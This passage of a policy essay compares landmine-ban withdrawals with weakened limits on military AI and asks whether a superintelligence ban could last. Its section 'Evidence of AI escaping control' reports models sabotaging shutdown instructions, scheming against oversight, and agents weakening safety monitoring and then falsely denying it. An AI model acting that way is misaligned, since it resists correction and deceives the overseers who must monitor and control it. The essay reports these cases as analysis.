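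Dividing *S* by (*V* − *R*) gives the chance of war above which a government has reason to leave. That is 16% in the first two rows. It falls to 8% if neighbours leave together, and rises to 80% if the enemy would respond by using the weapon too. Reciprocity is by far the strongest protection in this example. If the enemy's response would do at least as much harm as the weapon does good, the government never has a reason to leave.

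Doubling the weapon's value to 100 lowers the threshold to 8%, as halving the stigma does. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a withdrawal alone whether a government valued the weapon more, feared war more or cared less about shame. Telling these apart requires evidence from votes, military studies and interviews.

Once war has started, *p* is 1, so stigma has to outweigh the weapon's full value, and 8 is far below 50. Even in the last row, where the enemy would respond with the same weapon, the gain becomes 10, which is more than the stigma. A ban can therefore look secure through decades of peace and still give a government too little reason to keep it during an invasion.

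The wartime exit rule adds to the pressure to withdraw before a war, because governments have to decide while *p* is still uncertain. It probably led some governments to withdraw earlier.

Governments can also cheat in secret. Suppose that being caught brings a loss of 16, twice the loss from leaving openly, because the government has also lied. If it has a one in four chance of being caught, the expected loss is 4, less than the gain of 5 in the first row, so a government that would not leave openly would have a reason to cheat. Verification can help a ban mainly by raising the chance of catching cheaters. If inspectors raise it to one in two, the expected loss is 8, which is more than the gain.

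### The model and the record

The mine-ban withdrawals fit the model fairly well. Russia already used mines, so *R* was close to zero, and the 2022 invasion raised the five governments' estimate of *p*. If Urbonaitė is right that leaving together made the decision look legitimate, *S* fell too. But Lithuania had earlier withdrawn from the cluster munition treaty by itself and bore the full political cost, so in its case fear of war seems to have been enough without a joint exit.

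The model also fits several governments that stayed in the treaty. In the ten member states where armed groups lay mines, *p* is already 1, but minefields do little against insurgents, so *V* is low. Governments far from Russia have a low *p*. Norway fits only if one assumes a lower *p*, a lower *V* or a higher *S*, and there is no independent measure of any of them.

Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the mine ban treaty until the war ended, so the choice was between complying and breaking the ban. It evidently considered the mines worth more than the criticism it would face for using them.

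Among the older bans, the ban on gas held in Europe after 1939, even though war had begun and *p* was 1. In the model, that is possible only if *V* − *R* was no greater than *S*. *R* may well have exceeded *V*, because gas offered both armies a doubtful advantage and each side could expect heavy retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind. Unrestricted submarine warfare combined a very high *V* with an *R* that each side thought it could bear. In 1915 Germany seems to have given little weight to a response that was still months away, so the timing of retaliation matters as well as its size.

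The wars in which armies did not use gas on defenceless enemies are harder to explain. With *R* at zero and a war under way, either gas had little military value or stigma outweighed that value. Price and Tannenwald would choose stigma, and the Pacific islands are their best evidence. The model cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it includes no way to measure the value of gas or the strength of the stigma before an army decides whether to use it.

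The cases of Syria and the Soviet Union support the addition about cheating. Both stayed in their treaties while breaking them, expecting that violations were unlikely to be proved and would bring little punishment.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the chance of war as outside a government's control, but the five governments that left the landmine ban hoped to lower it by showing Russia that they would fight. Garbino and Anctil Avoine, in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, think this signal was the main reason for leaving, since they consider the tactical benefits of mines marginal. They point out that minefields failed to stop offensives in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. A government could therefore leave a ban even if it thinks the weapon has little military value, because leaving itself shows determination.

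The formula also omits the danger to a country's own people. Mines laid on its own territory mostly endanger them, as do duds from cluster munitions fired at troops there. Lithuania's notice promises fences, maps and clearance, which suggests that its government recognised this danger, but it is unclear how much weight the government gave it.

Alliances affect almost every term. NATO membership should make an attack on Estonia less likely. Allied aircraft and missiles can also partly substitute for mines, which lowers *V*. But an ally that uses a banned weapon makes that weapon more convenient to have. If allies privately express understanding, as Lithuania reported, they also reduce the stigma.

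Domestic law mainly changes how fast a government can act. American presidents reversed one another's mine policies in 2020, 2022 and 2025 without a vote in Congress. Lithuania needed a large parliamentary majority and then had to wait six months. Requirements like these give opponents time to organise, but they don't help when almost every member of parliament supports the change.

Habit and identity are the hardest problem, because they affect *V* and *S* before anyone compares them. An army that has not trained with a weapon for thirty years may not think to ask for it. In Norway, stigma may have lowered *V* as well as raising *S*, so the government may never have weighed the two. Finland had belonged to the mine ban for only thirteen years when it gave notice of withdrawal, and its army had never stopped considering whether it needed mines.

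## Have limits on military AI already given way under pressure?

Several limits on military AI have given way. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise to keep its AI out of weapons about a year later. Neither company cited government pressure as a reason. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, and the government shut it out of military work. Governments have never agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, and armies are giving their drones more autonomy while the talks continue.

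All of these limits restrict how AI is used, whereas a ban on frontier AI, such as the proposals to outlaw superintelligence, would restrict building it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept training stronger models throughout this period without breaking any of the promises described here. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence of whether promises hold when an army wants a capability, but weak evidence of whether a government would halt AI development at its own laboratories.

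### The pledges that companies dropped

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version dropped the general military ban. The new policy still prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, and the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the change only as making the rules clearer and more specific.

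OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the change by saying that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as the cybersecurity tools it was creating with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Army Technology, the company also said it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed such work.

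The second explanation is more convincing, because OpenAI was already working with a military agency when it removed the ban. It could have added an exception for defensive software, but it removed the whole ban. However, the ban may never have restrained anyone much. The Intercept had reported the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety. Two years later, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centered on whether it was enough to limit the use of AI to lawful purposes.

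In 2018 Google faced an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The promise appeared in a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which listed technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons, according to Love, Solon and Alba in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025).

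On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its pledge not to use AI for weapons. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with users' goals and widely accepted principles of international law. Google may now build a weapon if it considers the oversight appropriate, which the old rule did not allow. The change resembles a move from the Ottawa Convention's ban on mines back to the older rule that restricted them "where feasible".

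Google dropped its pledge after almost seven years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change by describing a "global competition" for "AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025). They also wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. Poland made a similar argument about mines, saying that accepting a limit gives an advantage to an enemy who rejects it.

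In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

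The contracts do not prove that either company changed its rules for money. But OpenAI could hardly have signed its contract under its old ban on military use. Google's old pledge covered weapons and some surveillance, so Google might have been able to do the logistics work without breaking it.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had done more military work than its rivals by then. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Its terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

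The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

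Both limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. It depended on the Pentagon to keep its word, much as members of the Ottawa Convention depend on one another to comply.

Anthropic defended the limits in different ways, and it objected to mass surveillance on principle. Amodei argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not yet adapted to this.

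His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current systems were not reliable enough and proper guardrails did not exist. He offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, an offer it did not accept. Anthropic could therefore abandon this limit without contradicting itself once its models improved, whereas the Ottawa Convention forbids mines however well they work.

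Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But the Pentagon rejected a supplier's right to set the limits. Thayer (2026) makes the best version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that commanders face uncertainty if the maker of a critical tool keeps control over its lawful uses.

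It is reasonable for an army to worry about having to consult a company in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage rules. After its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic said its limits concern broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military.

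### The price of refusing

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering essential goods. Amodei refused, pointing out that one threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied it was indispensable.

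On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. One of the laws he relied on defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging military systems. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

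Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. It told the appeals court in Washington that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

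The two courts later reached opposite results:

| Court and date | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| California district court, 27 August 2026 | For Anthropic on almost all claims | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and stretched the law |
| Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | Against Anthropic, 2–1 | The Pentagon had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a security risk |

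In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Officials later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

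Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the Washington court's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling left in place the limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The government had already argued that the California decision could not settle this case because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

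On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

A final victory in court would not guarantee that the limits survive. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, so a company could win, avoid punishment and still lose the Pentagon as a customer. At an early stage, the appeals judges also counted the war as a reason not to intervene on Anthropic's behalf.

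There is no public sign that Anthropic has given up either limit, so in that narrow sense they held. But the company faced a heavy penalty for keeping them, whereas governments that left the mine ban faced some criticism. Users rewarded Anthropic by pushing the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder, though it is unclear how much of the lost business that replaced.

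### The rival that signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day the government broke with Anthropic. He said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof that the limits would hold.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which include both of Anthropic's. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09, the policy the contract cites, requires careful testing but does not ban autonomous weapons.

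Critics therefore thought that OpenAI had accepted what Anthropic had refused. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use* argues that existing law has wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies at any time. OpenAI answers that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed. The post argues that a court probably would not read it that way. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and apologised after it leaked.

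OpenAI's case rests more on technology than on wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, keeps its own filters on them and gives engineers with security clearances a role in the work. A weapon that has lost contact with its base could not use a model that runs only in a distant data centre. These controls give OpenAI some means of verification, which Anthropic did not have. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's account, and contract documents show that the Pentagon asked it for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

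Public anger did not stop the deal, but it probably improved the terms. On 2 March, after a few days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that prohibits the deliberate monitoring of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Amodei had complained about this gap.

OpenAI's rules on weapons have changed several times since it dropped its first ban:

| Document | Position |
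|---|---|
| Usage policy before 10 January 2024 | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" use |
| Usage policy from 10 January 2024 | No developing or using weapons, but no general military ban |
| Pentagon contract, February 2026 | All lawful purposes, without independently directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control |
| National security principles, July 2026 | Targeting allowed under closer review, and people need not approve each action |
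| Usage policy from 20 November 2026 | No weapons work and no national security use, except with OpenAI's approval |

The July principles loosened the limit OpenAI had announced in February, when it said flatly that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI now requires "appropriate human judgment", which it says people can exercise by deciding in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long. A weapon that chose its own targets within those bounds would count as autonomous under the usual definition. The company attributed the new approach partly to changes in AI's capabilities and in "the global threat environment".

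OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the February restrictions are consistent with the new principles. They may be, because the contract never contained the outright ban described in the announcement. The post also supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which would move the decision from companies to Congress. For now, OpenAI decides through its own review process, and by late November a former Pentagon official, Caroline Zier, was leading its work on these limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

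OpenAI's deal gave the Pentagon a replacement on the day it lost Anthropic, its first choice. But OpenAI also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's supply-chain designation, and asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and retired senior officers filed another.

The five governments that left the mine ban gave one another political cover, but Anthropic refused alone, and Hegseth could tell it that other suppliers had no such concerns. If all four contractors had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting the limits and doing without the best models. The government's pressure and a rival's willingness therefore reinforced each other, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

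### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, under the same 1980 convention that produced the loose older rules on mines, and they still decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write them, and the governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

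The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. More than 120 states want a treaty, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for one by the end of 2026. The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against.

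Supporters of a treaty could follow Canada's 1996 approach to landmines and negotiate one among themselves, outside the consensus forum. They would probably get a stricter text sooner, but without the countries furthest ahead in military AI. So far they have stayed in the Geneva talks, where it took thirteen years to get permission to draft a text.

No binding international limit on military AI exists, so none has been broken. The United States has Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, which requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It has stayed in force through several administrations, probably in part because it forbids little. A defence secretary could rewrite it as easily as American presidents have rewritten their policies on landmines.

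The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing for these systems to play a larger role. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That is about a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish. Armies use "autonomous" for anything from automatic navigation to independent attack, so the name does not mean that all the command's drones will choose their own targets. But a command with a budget and a staff would give the Pentagon another reason to oppose strict rules.

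### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomy. A human pilot steers most small attack drones over a radio link, and jamming often cuts that link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low. Software that locks on to the target lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her estimate relies on information from people close to the Ukrainian programme and may be too high, but even half that gain would matter greatly to an army short of soldiers.

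In most of these attacks a person still chooses the target, and the software only follows it. Amodei called such weapons "partially autonomous" and vital to the defence of democracy. They do not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the step to full autonomy is fairly small. Software that can recognise and follow a tank can also search for one, and a drone out of radio contact cannot get human approval for a target.

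As a substitute, both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot disrupt the cable link, so the pilot keeps control to the end. The cable limits range and can snag, and each drone still needs its own pilot. Armies could therefore tolerate a rule that people must choose every target when they fly single drones, but it would severely limit swarms that one soldier launches together.

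Ukraine has lost little by making no commitment on autonomous weapons, and it has no reason to expect restraint from Russia, which is developing similar guidance. The company limits have not kept AI out of the war, because drone makers do not need Claude or ChatGPT and can use small recognition models that run on cheap chips. If the war lasts until the Geneva experts finish in late 2028, both armies will have to decide whether to accept rules on weapons they already depend on.

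## Would stigma attach to frontier AI as it did to mines?

Frontier AI lacks most of the features that made mines easy to condemn and to give up. More than a billion people use AI, the strongest military powers want it, and the disaster its critics fear most has not happened. But advanced AI may pose a danger that mines do not, because a system that escaped its makers' control would threaten the country that built it. This is the best reason to think a taboo on superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks) could last. So far, voters seem to accept this argument more readily than governments do.

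### Victims, everyday uses and money

Campaigners against mines could introduce people who had lost legs to them, but superintelligence has no victims because nobody has built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A government can take that estimate seriously, but the estimate gives the public nobody to feel sorry for. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that theories of superintelligence rest on assumptions that leaders are poorly equipped to check. AI has advanced greatly since then, which makes superintelligence easier to believe in, but the predicted harm is still an inference.

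Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it had many victims. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, which no army had used widely. Governments gave up little by agreeing to this ban, because armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

Unlike AI, mines also have no peaceful use that anyone would miss. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, and that the share who had never used AI had fallen from 33% to 27% in a year. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the same systems that could help design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's models alone, which weakens the objection that people would lose these benefits. But the same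 companies use the same kinds of chips to build both, and investors fund current models partly because they expect stronger ones.

AI companies also have far more to lose from a ban than mine makers did, and far more money to spend on resisting one. Finland's planned million mines would cost about €100 million. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls AI an engine of US economic growth and reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion. Fortune reported that OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year in late November 2026.

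### Military importance and a clear line

Many officers doubted that mines were worth keeping, but few would say the same of AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model so much that it threatened to commandeer it. However, much of the military value of frontier models is still perceived rather than demonstrated. Ukraine's drones rely on small recognition models, so an army could give up frontier AI and keep the guidance software that matters most at the front.

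The clearest demonstrated military value of frontier AI is in cyberattacks. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, which can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defensive partners. A government whose rival has such a model has no obvious substitute for one of its own.

A ban on frontier AI would also lack a clear line. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that limits on a weapon depend on how horrible it seems compared with its military value, and on practical conditions such as clarity. They thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but limits on particular uses might work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had argued much the same, on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology.

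A ban on superintelligence alone would be narrower, but its boundary is also hard to define. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, listed things that superhuman AI would be able to do, including solving mathematical problems that people had struggled with for centuries. A system could do that and still be worse than people at other tasks on the list, such as planning a military campaign, so governments could argue over whether it counted. A treaty could set a numerical limit instead, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, but it is hard to make people feel ashamed of exceeding one.

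Stigma may attach more easily to particular uses of AI than to AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, asked people in Britain how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Their average agreement was 6.13 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were fairly comfortable with the military using AI to study satellite images, which they rated 5.08 for appropriateness. But they rated a defensive system that destroys enemy units without human intervention 3.89, close to the middle of the scale. People can apparently reject autonomous killing in principle and still tolerate a defensive system that does it.

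### A weapon that endangers its owner

Mines have killed soldiers of the army that laid them, as happened to Australian troops in Vietnam, but they have never threatened to destroy the state that used them. An AI system that acted outside its makers' control might pose that threat, and so would be more like a contagious biological weapon, which can spread back to the country that released it.

This adds a cost to the earlier model of leaving a ban. Let *L* be the harm from losing control, and *q* the extra chance of it that a government's own project creates. The government then has a reason to build the system only if

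*p*(*V* − *R*) > *S* + *qL*

This risk does not depend on an enemy's reply or on anyone's disapproval, so it could last after the stigma had faded. But *q* includes only the extra risk a government creates by building superintelligence itself. If a rival is already building it, a government that abstains still faces the danger from the rival's system.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this problem with two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. The table applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

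| What the states do | Chance that state A wins | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| Both race | 50% | 15% |
| A pauses, B races | 18% | 12% |
| A races, B pauses | 82% | 12% |

A state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning and barely reduces the danger. If the winner takes everything, pausing while the rival races makes sense only for a state that thinks losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival also pauses, the threshold falls to 1.6. Between these thresholds, pausing together and racing together are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If losing the race is less disastrous, making the winner's advantage only 70% as large, the thresholds fall to 5.9 and 0.8.

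The model favors a moratorium by letting a state that pauses still win, so "pausing" means developing more slowly with perfect safety rather than stopping. The 15% is the researchers' own estimate, based on surveys of experts, and two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute. Still, the result is useful because it shows that fear of losing control can make states want a joint halt without giving either a reason to stop first.

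The history of biological weapons is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. The Soviet Union kept its secret programme running after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, although germs could harm its own people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the accident stayed small, and Soviet leaders could treat it as a failure of safety procedures. A government might draw the same conclusion from a limited AI accident, and it would probably then improve its safeguards and keep building.

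### Evidence of AI escaping control

The AI Policy Institute notes that testers have seen frontier models sabotage shutdown instructions and scheme against oversight. By autumn 2026 companies were also reporting misbehaviour outside tests. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

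These cases support part of the argument by showing that companies cannot reliably make their systems do only what they intend. They are much weaker evidence that a system could destroy its owner, since no published case left a company unable to regain control. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In October 2026 METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and it did not credit safeguards or alignment training. That reason will no longer hold as the models improve.

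Governments have reacted unevenly. Around the time of an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios dismissed existential risk from AI and its AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The US position had moved slightly by November 2026, when Trump met Xi Jinping. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, but neither government committed to stopping anything.

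Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety and the summit Britain held that year as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so at least one of those signs no longer holds.

### How much governments want frontier AI

American officials describe AI leadership as a national goal. Trump has said the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" (Pew Research Center, 2026) and that it is in a race for global dominance.

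American export rules show how valuable officials think AI is and how far commercial interests compete with that judgment. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to license some chip exports to China. In May the bureau clarified that companies with Chinese headquarters need licences for advanced chips even at sites abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November extended the licence requirement to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Few governments would license the sale of bomb-grade uranium to a rival, so the January decision suggests that Washington did not yet see chips as comparably dangerous, although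 the November rule treats even rented computing power as a strategic asset.

Washington also wants early access to its own companies' models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. According to an October Lawfare analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government can therefore stop a company from offering a model, at least temporarily. It used that power to control who had the technology, whereas states that banned mines had to destroy their own.

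Chinese statements are more mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao calling AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers", and an official warning that it may change the way wars are fought. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If its public behaviour reflects its aims, American leaders may be responding to a race that China has not fully joined. China could also be hiding its efforts, though, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years.

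### What voters say about a ban

American polls show broad support for slowing AI, but support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop it. In the same survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. But 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both.

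The AI Policy Institute's poll forced voters to choose. It proposed a temporary ban on systems stronger than today's until research proves them safe. Two later polls, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), included questions about the pace of development.

| Poll | Respondents | Question or choice | Result |
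|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until AI is safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Four options, including stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
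| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults nationwide | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose safety standards instead. Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That statement amounts to a conditional ban on superintelligence, but respondents could agree with it without rejecting another policy. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of voters also supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

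Most voters still prefer caution on AI when pollsters mention competition with China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, but does not publish the percentages. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that 8 in 10 preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

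Opinion can shift, however, when people consider competition with China. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project asked how quickly the United States should develop AI, then asked again after raising the prospect of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. In the same survey, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Gallup found that only 9% would put speed ahead of safety rules, but 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

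Those questions mostly concern rules and speed. Complying with a superintelligence ban that China ignored would be harder for voters to accept, and the evidence on nuclear weapons suggests that many would reconsider in a war. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) also reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Unless that changed, voters would probably do little to punish a politician who abandoned a ban.

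Evidence from other countries is mostly about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, among seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government, so public stigma has less direct influence there.

### Taboo, competition or deterrence

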